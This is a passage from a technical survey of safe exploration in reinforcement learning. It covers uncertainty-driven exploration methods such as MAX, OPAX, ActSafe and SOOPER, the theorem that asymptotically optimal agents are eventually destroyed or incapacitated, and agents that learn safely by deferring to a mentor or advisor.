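Many later methods still require the agent to be able to return but add a separate safety limit. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) let a rover visit a place only if the place is probably above a safety threshold and the rover can safely reach it and return from it. In a simulation of terrain from the same part of Mars, this rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A rover that obeyed the threshold but didn't check whether it could return quickly got stuck. One that checked only whether it could return drove over the edge of a crater, but this is weak evidence about Moldovan and Abbeel's method, because that rover's dynamics model treated Mars as flat.

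*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) applies a similar rule to more complicated dynamics and requires the agent to return within a fixed time. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, mainly speed up the calculations. On a Martian map of 40 by 40 squares, their agent finished exploring after 0.79 seconds of computing without breaking the safety limit, while an earlier method took 10.73 seconds and broke it once. They report 1,979 certified safe states, against 674 for the earlier method, but the map has only 1,600 squares, so it is unclear what they counted. They assume that the agent knows where each move leads and how sharply safety can change between neighbouring squares.

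Other researchers have the agent learn whether it can return. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train a second policy, a kind of fallback, to undo what the first one does. When the agent predicts that the second policy will fail, it goes no further. This reduced the number of irreversible mistakes but did not eliminate them. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a simpler method, in which the agent records how often it gets back to a state within a set number of steps after each action. The agent can't use these records to identify an irreversible action that it has never tried.

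In the grid version of the method in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), the robot must be able to get back even if it skids. The version for continuous spaces requires only that the robot is safe at each moment, because keeping track of every state from which it could return is too difficult. The robot can still get stuck somewhere safe and fail to finish its task.

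## Robots that seek out what their learned model does not know

Moldovan and Abbeel specified exactly which slopes their simulated Mars rover could climb, so it only had to learn the shape of the ground. A robot that doesn't know how its own legs or wheels will respond has more to learn. It can try random actions, but it usually learns faster by predicting which actions would be most informative and then taking them. Falling over is one of the most informative actions for a robot that has never done it.

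### Planning a trip to where the models disagree

Many exploring agents only react to novelty. They come across something new by accident, receive a bonus for it, and keep going back until the bonus wears off. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, proposed an agent that predicts where it will find something new before it goes there. Their method, MAX, trains an ensemble of $N$ dynamics models on different parts of the agent's experience. It then scores each action $a$ in each state $s$ by how much the models disagree about the result:

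$$u(s,a) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(P_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is the $i$-th model's probability distribution over the next state, and $H$ is entropy. The score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions.

*Information gain* is how much an agent expects an observation to change its beliefs about the dynamics. With several learned models, it can be computed as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose a robot has two models of what happens when it pushes a box. If both give a 50% chance that the box slides and a 50% chance that it tips, both terms equal 1 bit and the information gain is zero. Another push would not help the robot choose between the models, because their predictions are the same. If one model gives a 100% chance of sliding and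 the other a 100% chance of tipping, the average prediction is still 50–50, but each individual prediction has zero entropy. The information gain is then 1 bit, and one push would show which model is right.

MAX uses the score as its reward and ignores any reward for the task. It searches for the exploration policy with the highest total score by simulating possible courses of action with its own models, picking one model at random for each simulated step. It then follows that policy in the real environment, retrains the models on the new data, and plans again.

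This worked well in simulation. In a chain of 50 states, with "left" and "right" swapped in about half of them, MAX tried every possible transition within about 15 episodes, while two methods that reacted to novelty had tried about 40% after 60 episodes. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated walking robot using MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes, by which time reactive explorers had got only about halfway.

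Shyam and colleagues also tested whether the learned models were good enough to make the Half Cheetah, a simulated robot, run and flip. Random actions produced enough data for running, but the robot needed planned exploration to learn to flip. Presumably the agent had to throw the robot around a lot to collect those data, which is harmless in a simulator.

### Why a fall is worth so much

Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, put this kind of exploration on a firmer mathematical footing. Before each episode $n$, their algorithm, OPAX, looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

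$$J_n(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t<T}\;\sum_{j\le d_x} \log\big(1 + r_{t,j}^2\big)\Big], \qquad r_{t,j} = \frac{\sigma_{n-1,j}(x_t,a_t)}{\sigma}$$

where $x_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode and $d_x$ is the number of state variables. The model's uncertainty about variable $j$ after the previous episode is $\sigma_{n-1,j}$, and $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise in the system. Half of the sum inside the expectation is an upper limit on the information gain.

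This objective has no term for harm. Suppose a legged robot has a single state variable. On each step of its usual walk, the model's uncertainty is a tenth of the noise, so the step is worth $\log 1.01 \approx 0.01$. The robot has never fallen, and the model's uncertainty about the motion of a fall is three times the noise. Each step of a fall is therefore worth $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, about as much as 230 steps of walking. If the designers get better at keeping the robot upright, the model has less data about falling, which increases the reward for a fall.

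The bonus shrinks with each fall but doesn't vanish quickly. If the robot could repeat the same fall exactly, the usual formula for combining noisy measurements would reduce the bonus to about 0.64 after the first fall and 0.09 after the tenth. The eleventh fall would still be worth about nine times as much per step as walking. The objective also keeps the uncertainty fixed within an episode, so a plan that includes the same fall twice gets the full bonus both times. Shyam and colleagues noticed a similar flaw in MAX, which planned to loop between pairs of uncertain states in the chain rather than visit many different ones.

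OPAX also plans optimistically. The true dynamics are unknown, so at each simulated step the planner can choose any outcome within the model's confidence band, and it picks the outcomes that lead to the most information. If it is uncertain whether a robot can reach the top of a staircase, OPAX plans as though the robot can.

Sukhija and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth dynamics, the model's uncertainty eventually falls to zero for every state and action that the robot can reach within an episode. E3 does something similar in its worst case, although a smooth model can learn about some states from data on their neighbours. The guarantee also covers the bottom of the staircase if the robot can reach it by falling.

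Such a complete model is useful because an agent that learns a single task explores only what matters for that task, and has to learn again when the task changes. In simulated tests, OPAX's models performed about as well as an agent on the task it had trained for, and much better on other tasks. In the largest test, with 58 state variables, a robot arm explored four blocks and could then use the model to pick up and place, throw and flip them without further practice.

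### Safe under every plausible model

A team that shares four members with OPAX's later added a safety constraint. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as a *constrained MDP*, an MDP with a limit on the expected total cost. Each collision might add 1 to the cost. Because the designer sets the limit separately from the reward, the agent can't make up for extra collisions by earning more reward.

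The agent can't calculate the true expected cost, because it doesn't know the dynamics. ActSafe therefore keeps a set $\mathcal{Q}_n$ of all the dynamics models that are plausible given the data, and chooses its exploration policy by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{Q}_n}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\rVert\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f' \in \mathcal{Q}_n} J_c(\pi,f') \le d$$

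where $J_c(\pi, f')$ is the expected total cost of the policy if $f'$ is the true model, and $d$ is the limit, or budget. The agent is optimistic about how much it will learn and pessimistic about how much harm it will do. If even one plausible model predicts that a fast turn would put the robot over budget, the robot can't try it, however informative it would be.

The agent can try a slower turn that is safe under all the models. The data from this turn rule out some of them. If they rule out every model that predicted a fall, the agent can then try the fast turn. The set of permitted policies grows in this way for a fixed number of episodes, after which the agent maximizes task reward under the same safety constraint.

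As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within budget in every episode and ends with a policy close to the best one it can reach by widening the set. In their bound, the number of exploratory episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64. The agent also can't reach every safe policy. For example, a robot might walk and run safely but stumble at every speed in between. If it starts by walking and may change its speed only gradually, it will never find out that it can run safely.

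One experiment compared ActSafe with OPAX on a simulated pendulum, which was penalised for spinning too fast, and on a cart balancing a pole, which was penalised for moving too far from the centre. It also tested a version of ActSafe that used only its average prediction rather than considering every plausible model. Each agent explored for ten episodes. OPAX and the average-prediction version both broke the constraints, while ActSafe incurred no penalties. On the pendulum, ActSafe and OPAX both covered the state space well, but only OPAX left the safe region.

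As a result, ActSafe earned a lower final reward than either of the others. The unsafe explorers would have been the better choice in a simulator, where a pendulum that spins too fast does no damage.

ActSafe used neural networks for harder tasks, in which a simulated robot had to find its way past hazards using camera images. Because As and colleagues consider it impractical to keep an agent safe when it starts with an untrained network and no other knowledge, they gave every method 200,000 warm-up steps in which it could break the constraint without penalty. After that, ActSafe broke the constraint much less than three other methods and earned slightly less reward than one of them.

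They justify the warm-up as supervised data collection and point out that it made up less than 5% of the data. But the robot knows least during the warm-up, so that is probably when it is most likely to crash. On real hardware, somebody would have to make those 200,000 steps safe by other means.

### Handing control to a fallback policy

ActSafe decides whether a policy is safe before the episode begins. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, check each action during the episode instead. Their algorithm, SOOPER, has an exploring policy and a fallback policy, which usually earns less. Before the exploring policy acts, the agent estimates what would happen if it took the proposed action and then used the fallback policy for the rest of the episode:

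$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{fallback}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

Here $c$ is the predicted cost of each step, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. The $\lambda$ term penalizes model uncertainty. This makes the estimate pessimistic without searching all the plausible models for the worst one, which would take too long.

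If $C_t$ is the cost so far in the episode, the exploring policy may act only when

$$C_t + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d$$

Otherwise, the fallback policy acts. The agent therefore takes an exploratory step only if it expects that it can still finish the episode within budget afterwards. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover made a similar check, but for whether it could get home.

In this example with invented numbers, a model car has to reach a goal behind some tyres. The cost measures how hard the car hits the tyres, the budget is 10, and the fallback policy takes a slow route around the outside. The penalty is 20 times the total uncertainty, and the example ignores $\gamma$.

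| Proposed action | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Uncertainty penalty | Total | Policy that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate across open floor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Exploring |
| Turn towards a gap between two tyres | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | Exploring |
| Cut close to a tyre at full speed | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 | Fallback |

The car brushes a tyre as it turns, which adds 1 point to the total cost. With the predicted cost of the third action, the total would still be 4, well within budget. The penalty raises it to 12 because the car has little data on driving fast so close to a tyre. The fallback policy slows the car down and steers it around the outside.

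The agent then adds the whole run to its data, including the part that the fallback policy drove. Suppose this halves the uncertainty about the third action and what follows. The penalty drops to 4 and the total to 8, and the car may cut close to the tyre in the next episode. The car hasn't yet tried this action, so the improvement depends on the model generalising from similar ones.

### Optimistic planning inside the learned model

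SOOPER trains its exploring policy in simulation, using the learned dynamics model. The simulated agent can try anything, but the run ends as soon as the real agent would have to hand control to the fallback policy. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback policy would earn from that point.

For example, cutting close to the tyre might earn a reward of 80 if nothing interrupted it. But if it triggers the fallback policy, which would earn only 40 from there, the simulated run is worth about 40. The exploring policy therefore learns to take a slightly wider line that earns 60 without triggering the fallback.

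Wendl and colleagues tested this by removing the early endings. Without them, the agent continued to incur high costs in its proposed runs on the simulated cart and car. With the early endings, these costs decreased, and the fallback policy took over less often as training went on.

The agent also receives a bonus for model uncertainty at each simulated step, which encourages it to explore promising routes and collect data that will let more policies pass the safety check. It pursues the task from the start, whereas ActSafe spends its first episodes only on exploration. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within budget in every episode and its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. In their tests on the cart, however, the agent explored too little when the bonus was small and wasted time exploring when it was large.

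### Violations and rewards in the experiments

In their main comparison, Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks against SAILR, which also hands control to a backup policy, and two common methods that offer no guarantee during training. They trained each fallback policy in a simulator with slightly wrong physics, such as the wrong pole length, and then let the agents learn in another simulator with different physics. All the methods started from the same cautious policy. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on every task, and no other method that did so clearly beat its final reward.

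They also tried SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car, which received 60 commands a second and had to drive around three tyres. The fallback policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice the fallback policy's reward and stayed within the cost budget. In another trial, they trained the fallback policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the budget.

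The result is encouraging because delays in the controls and measurements make the car hard to drive. But the car could have stayed within budget and still touched a tyre. The penalty was the car's kinetic energy when it hit a tyre, plus an amount for leaving the permitted area, so a gentle bump added very little.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace SOOPER's uncertainty penalty with a more direct test. They randomly draw several complete dynamics models and accept a policy only if it stays within budget, with a small margin, under all of them. Their agent chooses the permitted policy with the highest predicted reward, unless that policy would encounter too little uncertainty, in which case it must choose a more exploratory one. When no permitted policy is informative enough, the agent stops exploring.

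They repeated the pendulum and cart tasks with 30 sampled models. Their agent stayed within the limits during training and came close to the best possible reward, while a version that checked only the average prediction broke the limits on both tasks. On the pendulum, their agent also learned a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe, which spent their first three or five episodes on pure exploration.

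Vignola and colleagues compared three ways of drawing the models. None led to a violation on the pendulum, and only the method that draws new models after every episode led to a violation on the cart, which was small. The average violation and its spread across the five runs are consistent with a single run exceeding the limit of 1.5 by about 0.13. The method they analyse theoretically had no violations on either task.

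They also tried a neural-network version on a physical toy car, this time with three training runs. It improved on the policy it had learned from recorded data and stayed within budget, while the version that used only the average prediction incurred higher costs. This is the most direct evidence from hardware that accounting for model uncertainty makes exploration safer, but three runs with a toy car are not enough to show how often the method would fail.

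### How far to trust the uncertainty

The proofs for ActSafe, SOOPER and Vignola's method require calibrated uncertainty, meaning that with high probability the true dynamics lie within the model's confidence band for every state and action throughout training. Gaussian processes can meet this condition if the designer's assumptions about the dynamics are correct. The larger experiments used ensembles of neural networks, which are not guaranteed to meet it.

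When the floor changed in Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor test, their ensemble's errors nearly tripled while its disagreement fell. In SOOPER, lower disagreement means a smaller penalty, so after a similar change the exploring policy would be more likely to keep control even though the model's predictions had become unreliable. Wendl and colleagues' agent stayed within budget when they added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1, but that test didn't cover a permanent change that all the networks miss.

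There is also a gap between the penalty in SOOPER's proof and one that is practical to use. The proof sets

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{C}$ is at least the largest possible cost of a step, $d_S$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ is the width of the confidence band and $\sigma$ is again the noise. With $\bar{C} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would add almost 6 to the estimated cost of a step that can really cost at most 1, so the exploring policy would hardly ever get to act. In practice, designers have to choose the penalty by experiment. On the simulated cart, larger penalties kept the agent within budget more reliably, and smaller ones earned more reward.

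Vignola's method has a similar gap. To guarantee that at least one sampled model is close to the truth, the number of samples $M$ must satisfy

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\!\big(1 - e^{-d_x(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure, and $B$ limits how far the true dynamics can be from the designer's initial model. The function $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the designer demands a closer match. With four state variables, $B = 2$, $\phi(\zeta) = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound requires about 490,000 models. Vignola and colleagues used 30 and say that far fewer are enough in practice. Their results support this for the tasks they tried, but the guarantee doesn't cover an agent with 30 models unless its assumptions are unusually favourable.

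### What else the guarantees assume

The designer must also know how smooth the dynamics are. The proof for SOOPER, for example, uses known limits on how much the next state, the reward and the cost can change when the state or action changes slightly. Engineers can estimate these limits for a car on an open floor, but contact makes them harder to estimate, because a car that just clears a tyre may hit it and spin round if it drives a centimetre further to the left.

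Some of the experiments don't satisfy this condition. In the tasks with hazards, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, so its rate of change has no finite limit. Vignola and colleagues' proof allows such jumps but still requires a correct value for $B$. The agents generally stayed within budget anyway, and these experimental results suggest that the methods can work where the proofs don't apply.

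All three methods learn in episodes, with a reset after each. Both Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues say that learning without resets is an open problem. The resets also weaken safety, because each episode comes with a new budget, and the budget limits only the expected cost. If destroying a robot has a cost of 1,000, nothing else has a cost, and the budget is 10, the constraint allows a 1% chance of destruction in every episode. A robot that took this risk each time would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 episodes. The designer can reduce the budget or raise the cost of destruction, but a stricter constraint makes it harder for the agent to find a policy that meets it.

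The cost function must also include the harm to be avoided. One of the walking tasks penalizes a simulated humanoid only for moving its joints beyond their limits. If the humanoid fell over with all its joints within those limits, it would incur no cost, and the uncertainty bonus could still reward the fall. Abbeel and Ng's team had a similar gap in their helicopter model, because the state did not include any measure of the strain on the rotor head.

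Wendl and colleagues show that the agent can learn the cost function from data, adding a margin for its uncertainty about the cost. The designer then doesn't have to write a formula for the harm in advance, but something still has to detect the harm and report it to the agent.

### Where the first safe policy comes from

The most important assumption is that the agent already has a safe policy. ActSafe needs at least one to start its safe set, SOOPER needs one to fall back on, and Vignola and colleagues require at least one that is safe under every model they initially consider possible.

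Wendl et al. and As et al. both reply that such policies can come from simulators or recorded data. A designer can train a policy in many versions of a simulator, with different friction or motor strength, and penalise it where the versions give different results. With recorded data, the designer can penalise the policy for going where there are few records. Both methods produce an overcautious policy, which is acceptable because the agent can improve on it later. SOOPER learned equally well in the end from three fallback policies with different levels of caution.

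The real car supports this reply, since a policy from an imperfect simulator was good enough to start with. However, the simulator's error must stay within the margin the designer allows for, and the designer can't fully check this without tests on the real robot. Using recorded data can also move the danger to an earlier stage, because records of the situations in which the fallback policy has to take over exist only if someone has already taken the robot into them. Records from ordinary, careful operation require no new risk, but they may contain little about those situations.

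A simple hand-written fallback policy avoids some of these problems. In one simulated test, Wendl and colleagues gave a competing agent a fallback policy that just braked. The agent stayed within budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose fallback policy could already reach a larger version of the goal. Braking also works better for a wheeled robot on level ground than for most other machines. A drone in a dive or a robot in mid-stride can't just stop, so its fallback policy has to recover from states that its designers may have little data about.

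## A proof that trying everything destroys or incapacitates an agent

An agent that has no safe policy to start from may have no good option. In an example that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Suppose that Heaven gives 1 point a step, Hell gives none, and the agent, which has no data to tell the actions apart, picks the left-hand one with probability $p$. Over $T$ steps, its expected regret is about $pT$ if Heaven is on the right and $(1-p)T$ if Heaven is on the left. The larger of these is at least $T/2$, so over 10,000 steps every algorithm has an expected regret of about 5,000 points or more in at least one of the two cases.

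Most agents don't have to choose so soon and could leave a suspicious action alone. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent can't avoid such actions forever if it is guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment. Under one further assumption, such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

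### Optimal in the end, wherever the agent is

The theorem covers more than MDPs. The next observation and reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, and the agent may never see the same situation twice. The only restriction is that the environment must be *computable*, meaning a computer program could calculate the probabilities.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h_{<t}$ of actions, observations and rewards, is its expected future reward:

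$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w_0 r_t + w_1 r_{t+1} + w_2 r_{t+2} + \cdots\big]$$

The weights $w_0, w_1, w_2, \dots$ make distant rewards count for less. They add up to 1, which keeps the value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means the maximum reward forever.

An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1:

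$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

Both values are measured from the agent's present position, so an agent in Hell meets the definition because no policy could do any better from there. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap between the values over the agent's lifetime shrink to zero. Both standards are much easier to meet than low regret against a policy that never fell into the trap, which is why Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial.

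*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes Inq, the first theoretical agent that meets the strong definition in all computable environments. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. Its probability of exploring shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that it never stops exploring for good.

The theorem also relies on the *No Heaven assumption*, which is that in the real environment, the agent's value never approaches 1. The agent may sometimes receive the maximum reward, but not for nearly all of the future it cares about.

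Finally, an event is *accessible infinitely often* if the agent keeps getting recognisable chances to cause it. For a drone that could break up in a dive, this requires four things:

- a recognisable context that recurs forever, such as hovering above 20 metres
- a policy that a program could carry out, such as a full-power dive
- a fixed number of steps for which the drone follows that policy
- a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, greater than zero, such that the dive breaks up the drone with at least this probability every time

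If no such combination exists, the event has become inaccessible.

### Why the agent keeps diving

Cohen and colleagues first show that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every computable policy infinitely often, from every recognisable context that keeps recurring. For the drone, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the drone completes the dive 12 times and never again, although it keeps returning to a hover above 20 metres.
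2. Imagine a second environment that matches the real one until the 13th completed dive, and then pays the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate it by counting dives, so it is computable, and the agent's guarantee must hold there too.
3. Since the drone never completes a 13th dive, its experience is the same in both environments, and so is its behaviour.
4. In the second environment, one more dive would raise the value to 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap is there each time the drone returns to the hover, so it never shrinks to zero.
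5. This contradicts the guarantee, so the drone must dive a 13th time. The argument works equally well for any other number, so the dives never end.

Step 4 of the proof is exact only if the dive takes a single step, because a reward several steps away counts for less. For longer dives, the proof proceeds one step at a time. If the drone completes the first four steps of the dive infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from the imaginary paradise, so by the same reasoning it also takes the fifth.

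The rest is arithmetic. If each dive breaks up the drone with probability at least $\varepsilon$, then

$$P(\text{the drone survives } N \text{ dives}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^N$$

With a 1% risk of breaking up on each dive, the drone has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 dives and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000. The dives never end, so the drone eventually breaks up with probability 1 unless it becomes unable to dive, for example because its motors fail or someone locks it away.

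It follows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues apply this theorem to the agent's destruction, and call an agent incapacitated if it has lost even the ability to destroy itself. They point out that a patient in a mental hospital can do harm with a pen, so an agent that can't do itself any harm must be able to do very little. The theorem also covers other events, such as an injury to someone under the flight path. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker version, in which the event either happens or does not remain accessible on a steady fraction of steps.

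### How far the theorem reaches

The proof depends on the imaginary environment in step 2. The agent must take seriously the possibility that a 13th dive brings eternal bliss after 12 dives that didn't. An engineer would rule this out at once. If its designers have told the agent that the dynamics are linear, or change smoothly from one state to the next, it doesn't have to consider such an environment, so the theorem doesn't apply. In Simchowitz and Foster's linear systems, for instance, small random inputs near the target were enough.

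Cohen and colleagues chose such a wide class of environments because they wanted to understand advanced agents in the real world, which isn't a fully observable, finite-state MDP. They argue that if the problem arose only in finite MDPs, it might disappear in practice as AI improved. This is a fair reason to study the general case, but an agent can consider a much narrower range of environments without being limited to finite MDPs. How much danger remains then depends on which environments its designers can safely rule out.

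The theorem also gives no deadline. Suppose the drone tries the dive with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. It never stops diving for good, but after a billion steps it will have dived only about 21 times on average, and with a 1% risk per dive it still has an 81% chance of being intact. It would take around $10^{217}$ steps to reach 500 dives. An agent could therefore do useful work for its whole intended life before the limit matters. But an agent that explores this rarely also takes a very long time to become optimal, so the guarantee is of little use to its owner in the meantime.

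The result is alarming only where destruction is possible to begin with. In some environments, disaster is inaccessible from the start, which is harmless. A chess program, for example, can't destroy itself by any move, and Cohen and colleagues agree that nobody would call it incapacitated.

Designers can also avoid the theorem by not requiring asymptotic optimality. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, weighs each by a prior probability, and maximises its expected reward. It isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent of the same kind, which has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second has a prior probability of one half of always giving 0; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. Trying the second action once at the start raises the expected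 value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so the agent should try it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Trying it again would then have an expected value of at most 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent takes the first action forever.

That seems sensible, but when such an agent stops exploring depends on its prior. With a different prior, it might try a lethal action on the first day or never try anything new. This is a problem for the objection that the theorem's lesson is to build agents like this one. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover had the same weakness, since its chance of getting home was an average over its own beliefs.

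### An agent that explores by watching

Cohen and colleagues conclude that agents should leave exploration to someone they can trust. They compare this with childhood, when parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." Their example agent, Mentee, has a *mentor*, a person or trusted system that can choose an action for it.

Mentee starts with a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. When it acts for itself, it follows an exploitation policy. It explores only by handing control to the mentor and watching, and it does this with probability

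$$\beta = \sum_{m \ge 1}\, \sum_{k < m} \frac{p_{m,k}}{m^2(m+1)}, \qquad p_{m,k} = \min\left(\frac{\eta\, G_{m,k}}{m},\; 1\right)$$

Here $G_{m,k}$ is the information that the agent expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from watching the mentor for $m$ steps. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily the agent asks. The agent has to consider long periods of watching because some facts can only be learned by watching many steps in a row, but longer periods get less weight. One-step periods contribute at most 1/2 to the probability, two-step periods 1/6 and three-step periods 1/12. Including periods that could have begun earlier gives each period some chance of being completed.

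Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee handing control to its mentor shrinks to zero, and that in the limit Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. The agent's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't keep learning substantial amounts forever. If it starts with 40 bits of uncertainty, it can't expect to gain a whole bit on more than 40 occasions. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict accurately what the mentor's policy would earn, and it would switch to that policy if its own earned less.

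In an experiment, Mentee ran on a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, and others were traps where the agent lost 30 points on every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq. Those three agents all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

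The mentor in this test never made a fatal mistake, and Mentee's prior helped too. It treated each square as equally likely to be empty, a wall, a source of reward or a trap. The agent thus expected a quarter of unknown squares to be ruinous, which would give an exploitation policy good reason to avoid them. Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee's exploration is safe but that the agent as a whole may not be, because it could generalise badly and destroy itself while exploiting. Abbeel and Ng's hope that exploitation policies would be benign therefore remains unproven for this agent.

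A broader objection to leaving exploration to a mentor is that the mentor has to get its knowledge from somewhere. On the Stanford helicopter project, a skilled pilot was trusted to explore, and the rotor head broke while the pilot was doing so. A mentor removes the danger only if it already knows enough or can learn the rest more safely than the agent could. The theorem also doesn't rule out all exploration by the agent. ActSafe explored on its own and stayed within its budget by forgoing any guarantee of finding every good policy.

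### Learning which actions a careful advisor would take

Mentee's guarantee holds only in the limit, and compares the agent only with its mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a stronger result for simpler environments. On each step, the agent either acts or delegates the action to an advisor. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take the best long-term action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$. The rest of the time, it may choose at random among the safe actions.

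The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the dynamics and the advisor's behaviour. It works in intervals:

1. At the start of an interval, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and adopts the best policy under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses that are still plausible. If the advisor would sometimes take this action in this state under all of them, the agent treats the action as safe and takes it.
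3. If even one hypothesis implies that the advisor would never do this, the agent delegates.
4. It updates the probabilities after every step, and permanently discards any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

This solves Heaven or Hell in one step. The advisor never goes to Hell, so it always chooses left under one hypothesis and always chooses right under the other. The agent can't be sure that either action is safe, so it delegates to the advisor and ends up in Heaven.

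Because the agent only needs the advisor to try the best action occasionally, it can learn to outperform the advisor by taking that action every time. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy. If the agent cares about roughly $H$ steps into the future, its total regret grows as $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations as $H^{1/4}$. Leaving out constants, an agent that looks 10,000 steps ahead loses 0.1 points a step and delegates 10 times, while one that looks 100 million steps ahead loses 0.01 points a step and delegates 100 times.

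With 100 hypotheses, however, the regret bound includes a factor of more than 1,000. Unless the proof's unspecified constant is very small, the bound would rule nothing out until the horizon reached trillions of steps. The theorem also covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

### When is a state unfamiliar?

A drone or a surgical robot will never be in exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to infinitely many states by letting the agent use the mentor's advice in similar ones. They assume *local generalisation*:

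$$\left\lVert P(s, \pi^m(s)) - P(s, \pi^m(s')) \right\rVert_{\mathrm{TV}} \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Here $P(s,a)$ is the probability distribution over the next state, $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in state $s$, and $L$ is a constant. The left-hand side is the variational distance that Abbeel and Ng used. In other words, if the agent does in state $s$ what the mentor would do in a nearby state $s'$, the outcome changes only a little.

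An ordinary learning algorithm, which would work well if no mistake were fatal, proposes an action in each state. The agent searches its record of earlier questions for the nearest state in which the mentor took that action. If that state is more than a threshold distance $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and records the answer. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random moments in familiar states, so that the learning algorithm keeps getting data.

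Suppose an AI surgeon proposes to cut. If the mentor has cut in a very similar case before, the agent goes ahead. If the mentor has only stopped in cases like this one, even the most similar case in which the mentor cut is very different, so the agent asks the mentor, even though the patient's condition is familiar.

For a run of $T$ steps with $n$ state variables, the threshold is $T^{-1/(n+1)}$, so the agent is pickier in longer runs, which give it more opportunities for a fatal mistake. To bound the regret, Plaut and colleagues split it into two parts. The first compares the states the agent reaches with those the mentor would have reached from the same start, and the second compares the agent's and the mentor's actions in the agent's states. The first part would make the regret almost as large as possible if the agent went to Hell while its mentor went to Heaven.

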